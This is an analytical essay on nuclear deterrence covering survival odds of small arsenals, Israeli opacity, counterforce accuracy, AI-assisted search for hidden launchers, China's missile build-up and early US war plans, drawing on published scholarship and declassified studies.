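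Denis Healey, the former British defence secretary, said that a 5 per cent chance of American retaliation would deter the Russians, but that it would take 95 per cent to reassure the Europeans. Five per cent is also the break-even chance of retaliation for the attacker in the earlier example, who stood to gain a prize of 10 or lose cities worth 200. But that figure rose to 35 per cent once waiting looked dangerous, so uncertainty that is enough to deter in peacetime may be too little in a crisis.

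### The arithmetic of twenty launchers

Suppose a state has 20 launchers with one warhead each, and each launcher has an independent 10 per cent chance of surviving a first strike. The chance that the strike destroys all 20 is 0.9 to the power of 20, or about 12 per cent. At least one launcher survives about 88 per cent of the time, even though the attacker destroys 18 on average.

The table repeats the calculation for lower chances of survival. The fourth column uses the earlier assumption that 80 per cent of surviving weapons work and 90 per cent of those get through defences.

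| Chance that each launcher survives | Average survivors out of 20 | At least one of 20 survives | At least one of 20 warheads arrives | At least one of 40 launchers survives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2 | 88% | 78% | 99% |
| 5% | 1 | 64% | 52% | 87% |
| 1% | 0.2 | 18% | 13% | 33% |

If the attacker values one city at five times what it hopes to gain, retaliation needs a better than 20 per cent chance of arriving to deter it. Twenty launchers would deter this attacker if each had a 5 per cent chance of surviving, but not if each had a 1 per cent chance.

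Adding launchers is an expensive way to make up for poor protection. If each launcher's chance of survival fell from 10 per cent to 1 per cent, a state would need about 210 launchers instead of 20 to keep an 88 per cent chance that at least one survives.

The attacker's task is harder than these figures may suggest. To be 95 per cent sure of destroying all 20 launchers, it has to cut each one's chance of survival to about one in 390. In 2006 the American political scientists Keir Lieber and Daryl Press claimed that the United States could do at least that well against the 20 Chinese missiles then in silos. Boyd reports their estimate as "well above 95 percent". He doubts that American leaders would gamble on it, given how much they spend to prevent a single nuclear explosion, and he points out that the estimate covers only the silos. A government with other warheads, or only with plutonium,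 might build a crude bomb over some months and smuggle it in by boat. Boyd cites Kenneth Waltz, a scholar who argued that small arsenals deter and who asked why states could not hide bombs if everyone believed that terrorists could. A smuggled bomb could be intercepted, and a shattered government might never build one, so this possibility adds something to *p* but probably not much.

### When one discovery finds every launcher

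The 88 per cent assumes that each launcher survives or is destroyed independently of the others. Suppose instead that there is a 30 per cent chance that the attacker can locate every launcher at once, perhaps from their crews' signals, and would then destroy them all. Otherwise, each launcher still has a 10 per cent chance of surviving. The probability that at least one of the 20 survives falls to 61 per cent (0.7 × 0.878). Building 80 more launchers of the same kind raises it to 70 per cent, and adding more cannot raise it further.

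Now suppose the state keeps to 20 launchers but divides them equally between trucks and submarines, and an attacker has an independent 30 per cent chance of finding each group. The probability that at least one group survives is 91 per cent, compared with 70 per cent for any number of launchers of one kind that a single discovery would expose.

These are the defender's odds, since the attacker would probably know whether it had made the discovery and would be deterred or not accordingly. With trucks alone, the defender runs a 30 per cent risk of facing an enemy that can locate all its launchers. Adding submarines cuts that risk to 9 per cent (0.3 × 0.3), and an attacker that had found only the trucks would still face a 65 per cent chance that at least one of the ten submarine launchers survived.

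The Soviet Union may have suffered something close to a common failure. According to *Nuclear Deterrence in the Computer Age*, a 2017 *International Security* policy brief by Lieber and Press, the United States trailed every deployed Soviet missile submarine during some periods of the Cold War. A few more submarines of the same design would have helped little unless the Americans ran out of boats to follow them, but the Soviet Union also had missiles on land, which did not depend on the submarines staying quiet. Britain has one type of weapon and usually one boat at sea, so it has no other force to fall back on.

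Generous, Cook and Pruet (2025) draw the same lesson for the United States in *Preserving Security in a World with Powerful AI*, a paper from the Los Alamos nuclear weapons laboratory. They doubt that anyone can modify existing weapons quickly enough to fix every weakness an enemy might discover with AI. They propose preparing a wide range of ways to retaliate, including designs the United States developed but never deployed, because one discovery would not defeat them all. They concede that this could set off an arms race. The approach also suits a rich country better than a poor one, since each new kind of weapon needs its own factories, bases and crews.

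### How many, where, and whether

An attacker can be unsure how many weapons its opponent has, where they are, or whether the opponent's leaders would fire the ones that survived.

The most familiar uncertainty is about where the weapons are. During the 1991 Gulf War, the American-led coalition carried out 1,460 strikes against Iraq's mobile Scud missiles, and Wu notes there is no evidence that it destroyed a single mobile launcher. He argues that even imperfect hiding helps, because it makes the attacker's leaders less confident. But weaker states usually keep their mobile missiles in garrisons and send them out only in a crisis or for training. A surprise attack could destroy the garrisons, or collapse the entrances of the tunnels where the missiles are stored and trap them inside. Missiles that moved constantly and at random would be much safer, but Wu thinks this is very hard to do.

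Doubt about whether a country would fire its surviving weapons usually helps the attacker. If a strike has destroyed the country's missiles but spared its cities, its leaders may hold back their remaining weapons for fear of losing the cities too. Bernard Brodie concluded in 1959 that a small nation would give the Soviet government "much pause" if it were certain to land one thermonuclear bomb on Moscow when attacked. Boyd thinks South Africa's experience counts against Brodie's conclusion. South Africa secretly built six bombs in the 1970s and 1980s, and its leaders debated whether a weak state could use such weapons against a much stronger one.

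Some governments try to remove this doubt by partly automating the decision. An essay from the Modern War Institute at West Point reports that Russia still maintains Perimeter, a semi-automated Soviet system that passes on launch authority if an attack cuts off the leadership. North Korea declared in 2022 that it would launch "automatically and immediately" if an attack endangered its command system. Such arrangements raise *p*, but they also raise the chance of an unintended launch.

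### Israel and doubt about numbers

Israel has never declared the 90 or so warheads that SIPRI estimates it has, a policy of deliberate secrecy that strategists call opacity. Opacity is a hard case for the claim that doubt deters, because an opponent that believed Israel had no nuclear weapons would have no nuclear retaliation to fear.

Outsiders have assumed for decades that Israel has nuclear weapons, and they argue only about how many. An attacker would therefore expect retaliation, but would not know whether it had destroyed every warhead. Suppose it has located 90 warheads and is certain of destroying all of them, but thinks it equally likely that Israel has 90, 95 or 100. It then faces a two-in-three chance that at least five remain. Only better intelligence about the total, not better missiles, would reduce that chance, and a total is difficult to confirm because it requires proof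 that no warheads remain hidden.

The absence of any attempt to disarm Israel is weak evidence that opacity about numbers works, because the neighbours that fought Israel had no nuclear weapons with which to attempt a first strike. Israel has also benefited from the other two kinds of doubt. Some of its weapons may be at sea, and its small territory makes it easy to believe that its leaders would use them if the country were about to be overrun.

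Opacity creates a risk for Israel too. It cannot publish what would trigger nuclear retaliation without admitting that it has nuclear weapons, so an opponent might cross that threshold unknowingly.

### What secrecy costs

Secrecy can protect a small force, but it also makes the threat of retaliation harder for opponents to see. The government has to reveal enough to convince them that the force is real without helping them target it.

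Rivals who cannot count a force tend to assume the worst. Wu thinks this helps keep the peace, because it is fairly easy to discover that a missile has been deployed and hard to discover whether its crew can launch it. Cautious planners assume that it works, so each side overestimates the other's ability to retaliate and holds back. That is plausible when planners are deciding whether to attack, but planners deciding what to build may respond to the same overestimate by building more. American politicians reacted that way to the imaginary "missile gap". According to the Modern War Institute essay, chronic doubt about the nuclear balance may lead to arms races and more aggressive spying, but it may also weaken the temptation to strike first.

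Secrecy also makes arms control harder. The United States and the Soviet Union promised in their treaties not to hide their forces from each other's satellites. They exchanged lists of weapons with the coordinates of each site, so anyone can now find their silos on Google Earth. A state with 20 silos that published their coordinates would give its enemies a target list. Chinese strategists have made this argument, as did the British and French governments when they stopped publishing parts of their figures.

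The two superpowers could be open about their arsenals because they had many more weapons and kept some of them in submarines, whose positions they did not have to disclose. A government with submarines can declare exactly how many warheads it owns and still leave an attacker uncertain, because the attacker also needs to know where the submarines are. A government that depends on a few land-based missiles can safely reveal less. It could let inspectors count its warheads without learning where they are kept, but rivals would then have to trust that there were no others.

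### Better aim and better sensors

Lieber and Press (2017) argue in *The New Era of Counterforce* that technology is removing the doubt that small forces depend on. They estimate in their brief that a warhead from an American submarine missile had about a 9 per cent chance of destroying a hardened silo in 1985 and has about a 90 per cent chance now, because submarines can fix their position more precisely and missiles have better guidance. They think a plausible strike could destroy 200 silos.

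If each shot is independent, two warheads aimed at each of 200 silos would leave two intact on average, with an 87 per cent chance that at least one survived. A third warhead per silo cuts that chance to 18 per cent and a fourth to 2 per cent. Three per silo means 600 warheads, about a third of those the United States has deployed. With the accuracy of 1985, the attacker would have needed more than 70 warheads per silo to match the effect of three today. Lieber and Press are therefore right that silos have lost most of their protective value against a state with a large arsenal.

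The attacker's shots may not be independent. If every missile had the same undiscovered fault in its guidance system, the first, second and third warheads aimed at a silo would all miss, and most of the silos would survive. No government can rehearse the whole attack against the real targets to rule that out.

Lieber and Press also expect hiding to become harder. The United States now has better radar satellites, drones and ground sensors than it had when it hunted Scuds, and it can pass the data to commanders much faster. They conclude that no way of basing missiles is inherently secure. Further cuts in nuclear weapons could be dangerous, they argue, because an attacker with improving conventional weapons and missile defences would have fewer targets to destroy. They want the United States to improve its ability to attack other countries' nuclear forces, which would make the problem they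 describe worse for everyone else. They accept that this may lead to arms races, but regard those as nearly inevitable.

Their case is strongest against small forces, which minimum deterrence relies on. They expect the most powerful countries to keep survivable forces while weaker ones struggle to. In *Living with Uncertainty*, Wu (2020) modelled hypothetical past nuclear exchanges and found that China's ability to retaliate was "far from assured" even in 2010. He takes this as a sign that deterrence needs rather little certainty of retaliation. China was not attacked, but that supports his conclusion only if another country wanted to attack it.

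### Searching with AI

In an interview with Luisa Rodriguez recorded in November 2025, Sam Winter-Levy and Nikita Lalwani of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace described how AI might find mobile launchers. The United States probably already collects more satellite images and intercepted signals than its analysts can read. China parades its launchers through Beijing, so there are plenty of pictures for training software to recognize them. Such software would be useful even if it couldn't locate each launcher exactly, since reducing the area to search also reduces the area to attack. At sea, AI might combine faint readings from thousands of sensors and send underwater drones to investigate the promising ones.

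Winter-Levy and Lalwani doubt that this would make a first strike attractive. Submarines patrol tens of millions of square miles of ocean. Radar hardly penetrates seawater, and only low-frequency sound travels far through it, with considerable distortion. Increased shipping is adding to the background noise. Missile submarines are so quiet that they have occasionally collided with other submarines. Software can extract a weak signal from noise only if the signal reaches a sensor.

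The defender can also respond cheaply. It can put netting over roads, drive its launchers faster, move them under cloud, or play recordings of a submarine through an underwater loudspeaker. Decoys make the most difference. If a state hides 20 launchers among 180 convincing copies, an attacker that wants to aim three warheads at every apparent launcher needs 600 warheads instead of 60. The Modern War Institute essay suggests that AI might help the hider as much as the searcher, for example by steering underwater drones that imitate a missile submarine or by inserting false images into a satellite feed. Decoys fail if the attacker's sensors can distinguish them from the real thing, so the defender has to keep improving them.

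The attacker must also destroy everything at nearly the same moment, because any launcher it leaves until later may fire. This is especially difficult with submarines, because an attacker that knew a boat's position only roughly would quickly use up its arsenal spreading nuclear warheads over a large stretch of ocean. *Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike*, an essay posted on an internet forum, describes how the attacker could instead disable the command system for a few minutes or hours and use the delay to hunt down the remaining weapons. Rodriguez's guests also worry about command networks, because a bunker 700 metres underground is safe from bombs but the digital links to it may not be safe from hackers. Trucks and submarines hide in different ways, but they share a weakness if they all wait for an order over the same links.

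Even so, a president would have to believe the software. Lalwani imagines officials reporting that an AI system knew with certainty where all of China's weapons were. The president might not believe it, and acting on it would mean launching hundreds or thousands of nuclear weapons based on a system that had never faced a real test. This is good reason to think that some doubt would outlast a large technical lead, but it does not show that the doubt would be enough to deter a leader who thought war was coming anyway.

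Winter-Levy accepts that AI might produce detection methods that nobody can now foresee. He thinks the outcome depends on whether AI improves faster than threatened states can adapt. A state can see a rival covering the seabed with sensors and respond. But it might not notice that the rival had found a better way to analyze its existing images, and would then keep relying on a hiding place that no longer worked.

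The forum essay argues that doubt mainly gives a state time to build weapons that are harder to find. It concludes that states without an AI industry could not use that time well. The time may also be too short. Generous and colleagues note that the United States formally began building its first Columbia-class missile submarine in 2020 and expects to finish it in 2031. A state that learned its submarines had become visible might need a decade to replace them, and until then it would have to rely on decoys and on the attacker's doubts about its own ability to find them.

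## China: from a handful of missiles to a growing force

China tested its first atomic bomb in October 1964, but it had no missile that could reach Washington until the early 1980s. It had four by the early 1990s and about twenty by the end of that decade. These missiles, DF-5s, sat in fixed silos and took a long time to fuel. China had no early-warning system, and its only missile submarine never went on patrol. Since about 2020 it has been building hundreds of missile silos. Whether China has abandoned minimum deterrence depends partly on what its leaders thought was enough when they had so few missiles.

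### Why a few missiles seemed enough

*China's Search for Assured Retaliation* (Fravel and Medeiros, 2010) collects Chinese leaders' statements about nuclear weapons from party documents and memoirs. Shortly after China's first nuclear test, Mao Zedong told the American journalist Edgar Snow that "to have a few is just fine". According to Richard Nixon's memoirs, Mao said in 1967 that "when I have six atomic bombs, no one can bomb my cities". Deng Xiaoping said in 1983 that if the superpowers tried to destroy China, "they themselves will also suffer some retaliation". Neither leader said how many weapons had to survive an attack or how much damage the retaliation had to do.

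China's leaders could be vague because they wanted nuclear weapons only to prevent a nuclear attack on China and to stop stronger states from bullying it with nuclear threats. They did not expect the weapons to win battles, and they did not promise to protect allies with them. An attacker could therefore gain only what it could get from China itself, as in Gallois's argument for France.

In 1964 China also pledged never to use nuclear weapons first. A state that will fire only after a nuclear attack does not need to fire quickly, so China could store its warheads away from its missiles and train crews to fit them at the launch site. Separate storage reduced the risk of an accidental or unauthorized launch, but it made the force depend on warning, because a surprise attack would have caught most missiles without warheads. According to the government's 2008 defence white paper, the missile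 force would go on alert if China came under nuclear threat. Wu concludes that Chinese leaders cared more about political control of the weapons than about their survival.

China's weakness was only partly a choice. During the Cultural Revolution, the political upheaval of 1966 to 1976, the army's main research academy lost 70 per cent of its authorized staff. A plant that made guidance equipment for the DF-5 produced seven units between 1971 and 1977, and five in the first half of 1978. The missile force did not open a strategy research office until 1978, and officers could not question Mao's views. But Wu estimated in 2013 that China had enough plutonium and enriched uranium for 450 to 640 warheads, and it had built only about 240. Even allowing for a reserve of material, China could have built more.

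### What Moscow and Washington thought

Wu also tried to find out when China's opponents began to believe it could retaliate. In 1969 Soviet and Chinese troops fought on their border, and Soviet leaders seriously considered a nuclear attack. China had two bombers and a few medium-range ballistic missiles. Most of its leaders left Beijing, and its nuclear forces went on alert for the only time in the period Wu covers. Premier Zhou Enlai told his Soviet counterpart that China would resist "to the end", but he did not mention nuclear retaliation. The Soviet marshal Nikolai Ogarkov said privately the next year that a large nuclear strike would mean world war and a limited one would mean endless guerrilla fighting. If anything deterred Moscow, it was probably the prospect of a long war against a huge country.

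In August 1971, Henry Kissinger still thought the United States had some ability to disarm China. By 1974, American intelligence credited China with "a modest but credible nuclear retaliatory capability against the USSR". Between those dates, China had deployed about 25 DF-3s, mobile missiles with a range of 2,650 kilometres. They were poor weapons, each needing about four hours of preparation and a convoy of service trucks. But if each had even a 10 per cent chance of surviving an attack, there was a 93 per cent chance that at least one would survive.

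Chinese leaders took another ten years to reach the same conclusion. In the mid-1970s, Zhou warned that the missile force could become an "empty shell". Most of its crews could not launch without outside technicians. Wu dates the leaders' confidence to 1984, when the force began combat duty. American analysts could not see how badly trained the crews were and assumed that the missiles worked.

This history is better evidence of what people believed than of whether deterrence worked. The American estimate does not show that Moscow changed its plans, and Soviet internal estimates are unavailable.

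In Wu's later model, China's ability to retaliate was far from assured even in 2010. It was also far from assured against the Soviet Union in 1984, the year Chinese leaders became confident. The leaders may have misjudged their chances, but Wu believes a modest chance of retaliation was all they wanted.

### Four readings of Chinese strategy

Marshal Nie Rongzhen, who oversaw the weapons programme, wrote in his memoirs that China needed *qima* means of striking back after a surprise nuclear attack. Fravel and Medeiros translate the word as "minimum". Wu translates it as "rudimentary" and infers that Nie expected retaliation to be possible but not certain. One adjective is weak evidence for that inference, especially as Fravel and Medeiros could not find the statement in Nie's collected military works or the official chronology of his career.

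Jeffrey Lewis, an American specialist on China's nuclear forces, took the title of his book *The Minimum Means of Reprisal* (2007) from Nie's phrase. He argues that Chinese leaders thought deterrence hardly depended on the size, make-up or readiness of a force. A reviewer for the Arms Control Association, a Washington advocacy group, called the book "part history and part polemic".

Fravel and Medeiros object that Lewis infers what the leaders believed from the small force they built. They prefer the label "assured retaliation", because the leaders insisted that some weapons had to survive. Wu thinks this label overstates the standard China set itself, because China could have come closer to assured retaliation by putting its missiles on alert and chose not to. His argument has the same weakness as Lewis's, since he also infers beliefs from behaviour. Fravel and Medeiros rely more on what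 the leaders said, but the leaders never defined their terms.

The political scientist Alastair Iain Johnston argued in the mid-1990s that Chinese strategists were moving towards "limited deterrence", the ability to hurt an opponent at every stage of a nuclear war. Wu wrote in 2013 that events had proved Johnston wrong.

The four accounts imply different responses to improvements in American weapons.

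| Account | What Chinese leaders want | Likely response to better American weapons |
|---|---|---|
| Lewis: minimum means of reprisal | A small force of almost any kind | Little change |
| Wu: first-strike uncertainty | An attacker that cannot be sure of destroying every weapon | Enough improvement to preserve the doubt |
| Fravel and Medeiros: assured retaliation | Confidence that some weapons will survive | As many weapons, and as much protection, as that confidence requires |
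| Johnston: limited deterrence | Options at every stage of a nuclear war | Many more weapons, including short-range ones ready for use |

### The build-up

In 2021 researchers at the Federation of American Scientists and elsewhere disclosed that China had begun building hundreds of missile silos. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Nuclear Notebook* (2021) put China's stockpile at about 350 warheads that year. Kristensen and Korda put it at about 620 in January 2026. China added about 110 warheads in the ten years to 2021 and about 270 in the next four or five. It added only about 20 in 2025, but Kristensen and Korda expect growth to continue over the coming decade.

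The Pentagon's 2025 report to Congress assessed that China had loaded more than 100 missiles into three silo fields. *SIPRI* (2026), a summary of SIPRI's findings by the German broadcaster DW, gives a looser figure of "hundreds" for the same fields and describes another 30 silos under construction in mountainous areas in the east. According to Kristensen and Korda, China already has more launchers for intercontinental missiles than either Russia or the United States. They think it could also have at least as many of the missiles as either country by about 2030, though far fewer warheads.

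China has also begun to change how it handles its warheads. Kristensen and Korda believe most are still in storage, but the Pentagon thinks a few mobile missile units may now carry warheads during exercises. American officials have said privately that a Chinese submarine on nearly continuous patrol may be armed. China is developing an early-warning system, a new class of missile submarine and a new strategic bomber.

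Few specialists predicted growth on this scale. In *Assuring Assured Retaliation*, Cunningham and Fravel (2015) warned that American advances might put strong pressure on China either to expand its force under the same strategy or to abandon the strategy. In *Why China Won't Abandon Its Nuclear Strategy of Assured Retaliation*, a policy brief for Harvard's Belfer Center based on that article, they nevertheless judged that China was "unlikely to dramatically increase" its force but would expand it modestly.

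Lewis's account explains China's buildup least well, because leaders who thought size and readiness hardly mattered would have had no reason to increase both. Wu's account also has trouble explaining it. In an abstract published by Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory (2019), he judged it "highly unlikely" that the United States could push China's deterrent below its 2010 level. If that level was enough, China did not need hundreds of silos to maintain it. Either its leaders were less confident than Wu or they had come to want more than doubt in the attacker's mind.

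### Beijing's account

The Chinese government presents its nuclear policy as unchanged. In 1964 it pledged not to use nuclear weapons first and said it opposed arms races. Its 2008 white paper said that China did not aim its missiles at any country in peacetime. The government has generally kept the size and location of its forces secret, and other small nuclear forces have the same reasons for secrecy.

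Deng's remarks allow for a larger force. He told Chile's foreign minister in 1978 that China would stop developing nuclear weapons once it had the power to counterattack. In 1981 he said of the nuclear powers, "we will have more if they have more". By that reasoning, a threat to China's ability to retaliate would justify building more weapons.

Chinese military writers describe such a threat. *PRC Writings on Strategic Deterrence* (2023), from the American research organization CNA, covers Chinese publications mainly from 2017 to 2022. Many of the writers argued that new military technology was upsetting the balance that had let China manage with a fairly small force, and that Beijing could no longer be confident of deterring other countries. Wu has warned Western readers against treating everything a Chinese officer publishes as official policy. But the worry is widespread in these writings,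 and their dates fit the view that it could help explain the silos.

### A more expensive threshold

The simplest explanation for the growth of China's force is that its leaders want the same retaliation as before but need more weapons to be sure of it. Suppose they want ten warheads to reach the United States. If 10 per cent survive an attack, 80 per cent of the survivors work and 90 per cent of those get through defences, China needs about 139. If better American sensors and precision weapons cut survival to 5 per cent, and better missile defences let only 60 per cent through, it needs about 417, three times as many, to do the same damage.

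This arithmetic shows that the explanation is possible, but a planner could choose rates that justify almost any number. American missile defences make the number harder to set. Wu notes that nobody knows how much doubt is enough to deter an attacker that can hope to intercept the surviving missiles, and that Washington refuses to accept limits on its defences.

This explanation only partly accounts for the silos. An attacker that aimed two warheads at each of 300 silos would use 600 warheads, about a third of the number the United States has deployed. China could leave many silos empty and force the attacker to target them all. But at the accuracy that Lieber and Press estimate, only about three silos would survive. Silos are much more useful to a state that can fire its missiles before the attacking warheads arrive.

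American officials asserted throughout 2020 that China was moving towards a launch-on-warning policy. SIPRI pointed out that this would require keeping warheads on the missiles. China was interested in the idea before it could carry it out. Fravel and Medeiros found a passage in a 1987 Chinese military textbook that seems to express the hope of launching on warning or under attack.

Specialists disagree about whether launch on warning would be a new strategy. Wu lists it among four ways to assure retaliation, along with having many weapons, very quiet submarines, or mobile missiles that never stop moving. In 2013 he thought China had none of these. China now seems to be pursuing at least a large arsenal, very quiet submarines and launch on warning. Cunningham and Fravel classify launch on warning as a first-use posture, presumably because China's missiles could leave before any enemy warhead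 had exploded. If China launched on a false warning, it would have started a nuclear war.

China's pledge of no first use is also harder to maintain if the United States can destroy Chinese missiles with conventional weapons. China would then have to choose between losing its deterrent and breaking its pledge. A larger force that could survive such an attack would make the choice less urgent. The Belfer Center brief predicted that China would allow "limited ambiguity" about the pledge.

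### War-fighting and coercion

The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission described China as "moving beyond a minimal deterrent" in the title of *China's Nuclear Forces* (2021), part of an annual report to Congress. It also wanted a study of whether the United States had enough weapons to deter both China and Russia.

To limit the damage to itself in a nuclear war, China would need enough accurate warheads to destroy most American forces. It does not have them, since American submarines alone carry more warheads than China owns. Adding launchers faster than warheads also makes more sense as a way to give an attacker more targets than as preparation for a long nuclear exchange.

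China might instead want to use its force for coercion. It could attack Taiwan with conventional forces and rely on its nuclear weapons to discourage the United States from intervening or threatening nuclear use. It would not need nuclear superiority to do this. According to Fravel and Medeiros, China sped up its nuclear modernization after the Cold War, as relations with Washington worsened and the risk of war over Taiwan grew. In *China now has the nuclear strength to hit back* (2020), the Philippine broadcaster ABS-CBN quoted a former Chinese colonel as saying that missile tunnels, better missiles and protected waters for submarines had "drawn a bottom line", so a confrontation with the United States was unlikely to become a massive invasion. He does not speak for the government, but he was describing protection from invasion as well as from nuclear attack.

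This is hard to separate from Mao's wish not to be bullied. Beijing would see a force that prevents the United States from threatening China in a war over Taiwan as defensive, while Taipei would see it as coercive. Better evidence of a change in strategy would be low-yield weapons kept ready for battlefield use, exercises in which China fired first, or the end of the no-first-use pledge. In *China and Nuclear Weapons*, a Brookings Institution study, Talmadge (2019) thought that China's improvements were largely meant to help its forces survive and did not signal a move away from the pledge, but she was writing before the silo fields were discovered.

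### Status and means

China may also be expanding its arsenal for status, because great powers have large arsenals. Mao complained in 1958 that without the bomb "others will say that you don't count". In September 2025 China paraded land-, sea- and air-launched nuclear weapons together for the first time. Matching Russia and the United States in intercontinental missiles would be a clear sign of equality. But China did not announce its silo fields before outside researchers found them, which would be odd if it built them for prestige. Chinese leaders also wanted status during the decades when they built very little, so the desire for status cannot by itself explain why they changed course.

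American policy may connect status and security. Talmadge notes that Washington has long resisted acknowledging that the United States and China are vulnerable to each other's nuclear weapons. Defense Priorities (2022), a Washington think tank that favours a more restrained foreign policy, argues that this mutual vulnerability already exists and that the larger American arsenal is a "worthless" luxury. If the Chinese government wanted Washington to admit the vulnerability, it might expand its arsenal until Washington could no longer deny it.

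China's growing wealth matters under all these explanations. The organizations that the Cultural Revolution crippled have recovered, and China can now afford the survivable force that General Zhang Aiping, soon to be defence minister, asked for in 1981. A lack of money may explain some of China's earlier restraint, as it partly explains Britain's and France's.

On the evidence so far, a wish to make retaliation more certain explains China's build-up better than preparation to fight a nuclear war does, though coercion could also be a motive. China's plutonium supply may help to show how far it intends to go, because filling all its silos would take many more warheads and probably much more plutonium. China could leave many silos empty if it mainly wanted to give an attacker more targets. Wu's estimate of 1.8 tons would have been enough for 450 warheads at four kilograms each, but 620 would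 need about 2.5 tons, so either Chinese warheads use less plutonium than he assumed or China has more of it.

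## Punishment alone or the ability to limit damage in a war

China may want hundreds of launchers so that it can still threaten the damage it once threatened with twenty. The United States had thousands of weapons in the 1960s, although its defence secretary, Robert McNamara, said that 400 delivered warheads would be enough to deter. Some of the excess came from rivalry between the armed services, and some was meant for tasks that a threat of punishment cannot accomplish.

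McNamara tried to divide U.S. nuclear forces by purpose in a September 1963 conversation with General Maxwell Taylor, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff (Burr 2020, *A Short Documentary History of U.S. Nuclear Posture during the Cold War*). One block of forces would be able to destroy the Soviet Union "as a viable society". A second would limit damage to the United States by destroying Soviet weapons. A third would be whatever a full first strike needed, if anyone could show that such a strike was worthwhile and possible. Advocates of minimum deterrence want only the first block, and usually a smaller version of it.

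### The first war plan

The plan that McNamara inherited served all these purposes at once. The Single Integrated Operational Plan, or SIOP, took effect in April 1961 and combined Air Force and Navy weapons in one attack on the Soviet Union, China and their allies. The Joint Chiefs of Staff's *The JCS Single Integrated Operational Plan—1962 (SIOP-62)* (1961), a briefing for President Kennedy, describes how planners started with more than 80,000 possible targets and judged 3,729 of them essential. They covered these with 1,060 aim points, since one weapon could often destroy several neighbouring installations. The United States would send 2,244 bombers and missiles carrying 3,267 weapons if it had at least 14 hours to prepare, and 1,004 carrying 1,685 if it had 15 minutes' warning.

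About 800 of the aim points were military. Planners wanted a 95 per cent chance of destroying any target that directly threatened the United States, so they assigned several weapons to some aim points. Their criteria for destruction were also demanding. *The Creation of SIOP-62* (Burr, 2004) notes that a city like Nagasaki needed three 80-kiloton weapons under these criteria, although the bomb dropped on Nagasaki itself was 22 kilotons. Nobody in the Pentagon had the job of deciding how many weapons the country needed, and the planners found a target for every weapon the services supplied.

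The Joint Chiefs estimated that the full attack would kill about 108 million Soviet citizens, half the country's population, and 104 million Chinese. The commandant of the Marine Corps objected that the plan would strike Communist countries whether or not they had joined the war. President Eisenhower said the plan "frighten[ed] the devil out of me", but approved it.

The planned American attack with 3,267 weapons would have inflicted enormous punishment on the Soviet Union but done rather little to protect the United States. The Joint Chiefs expected it to severely damage only 42 per cent of Soviet strategic forces even if the United States struck first, and they told Kennedy that some Soviet weapons would hit the United States under any circumstances.

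### What the extra weapons were for

Damage limitation means reducing the harm a country would suffer in a nuclear war by destroying or intercepting the opponent's weapons. The argument for it is that if deterrence fails, a government that can only punish could kill the attacker's people but not save its own. Limiting damage by counterforce requires at least one warhead for every enemy launcher, and the warhead has to arrive before the launcher fires.

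Extended deterrence, the use of nuclear forces to protect allies, creates a second demand. In 1949 a panel led by Air Force general H. R. Harmon studied the war plan at the time, which aimed 133 atomic bombs at Soviet cities. The panel concluded that even a perfect attack would not seriously impair the Soviet Union's ability to seize parts of Western Europe. Allies want an invasion stopped as well as avenged, so planners added airfields, supply lines and armies to the target list.

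The ally's enemy must also believe that the United States would fire. Suppose Soviet leaders value Western Europe at 60 units and their own cities at 200, so that the chance of American retaliation has to exceed 30 per cent to deter an invasion. They might put that chance at 10 per cent if the United States would lose 100 million people by retaliating, and at 40 per cent if it would lose 10 million. Damage limitation is supposed to protect allies by making the threat less suicidal to carry out. The United States then needs weapons to limit its own losses as well as weapons to stop an invasion.

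Controlling escalation means using a few weapons while giving the enemy a reason not to use many. During the Berlin crisis of 1961, Kennedy's advisers doubted that Moscow fully believed the threat of general war. They drew up a sequence that began with small probes of the access routes and moved through an embargo and conventional fighting to "selective nuclear attacks", with general war last. The SIOP, the US nuclear war plan, was poorly suited to this. The Joint Chiefs warned that most weapons held back from the first attack might not survive. They also doubted that Soviet leaders could tell an attack on military targets from an attack on everything, because so many bases lay near cities and fallout would reach both. A president who wants to fire selectively needs protected reserves, plans for small attacks, and communications that keep working. Hidden submarines supply the reserves, so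 this mission requires fewer additional warheads than the others.

The force needed to end a war on good terms has no obvious limit. If each side stops when it has more to lose than to gain, a government that wants to bargain well must have weapons left to threaten with after every exchange, and preferably more than the enemy has. How many it needs depends on how many the enemy has left, which it cannot know in advance.

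### Counting silos

A force that threatens cities can stay the same size while its opponent builds up its arsenal. But the size of a counterforce attack depends on how many missiles the opponent has, how well it has protected them and whether it has already fired them, as Leitenberg (1985) notes in *United States Counterforce Nuclear Weapon Capabilities*.

Suppose an opponent has 300 silos, and each attacking warhead has an independent 80 per cent chance of destroying the silo it is aimed at.

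| Warheads per silo | Warheads used | Silos left, on average | Warheads spent per extra silo destroyed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 300 | 60 | 1.25 |
| 2 | 600 | 12 | 6.25 |
| 3 | 900 | 2.4 | 31 |
| 4 | 1,200 | 0.5 | 156 |

Extra warheads quickly become less effective because most of them hit silos that have already been destroyed. Even with three warheads per silo, there is a 91 per cent chance that at least one silo survives. If the opponent builds 300 more silos, the attacker needs about 1,575 warheads instead of 600 to leave the same 12 silos intact. A state that wants to deliver 100 warheads on cities needs no more warheads than before, provided its own force is still as hard to destroy.

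Stronger silos also use up the attacker's warheads. Leitenberg's example is a moderately accurate missile that threatens a silo able to withstand 300 pounds of blast pressure per square inch, and probably not one that can withstand 2,000. A formula in *A Summary Study of Strategic Offensive and Defensive Forces of the U.S* (1964), a Pentagon analysis, shows how large the difference is. It gives the chance that a target survives one warhead as

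**0.5^(L²/CEP²)**

where *L* is the distance within which the explosion destroys the target and CEP is the distance within which half the warheads land. Close to an explosion, blast pressure falls roughly with the cube of distance, so the stronger silo cuts *L* by a factor of about 1.9. An 80 per cent chance of destroying the silo then drops to about 37 per cent. The attacker would need seven warheads per silo, or 2,100 in all, to leave 12 of the 300. If it could halve its CEP instead, the chance would go back up to about 84 per cent. Each side can therefore undo the other's work, and neither can say in advance how many warheads counterforce will require.

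### The Pentagon's studies of 1964

McNamara's analysts tried to find out what damage limitation would cost. *Damage Limiting*, a study completed in January 1964, compared fallout shelters, missile interceptors, defences against bombers and strikes on Soviet missiles before they were launched, all for a war in about 1970. The analysts assumed that the Soviet Union would have 750 missiles, 250 of them on submarines or in places that American missiles could not target.

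If the Soviet Union aimed all 750 at American cities and the United States had spent $28.1 billion on the best mixture of measures, 69 per cent of 210 million Americans would survive. That is about 45 percentage points, or 95 million people, more than with no preparations. The saving is too large to dismiss, but the other 31 per cent, 65 million people, would still die.

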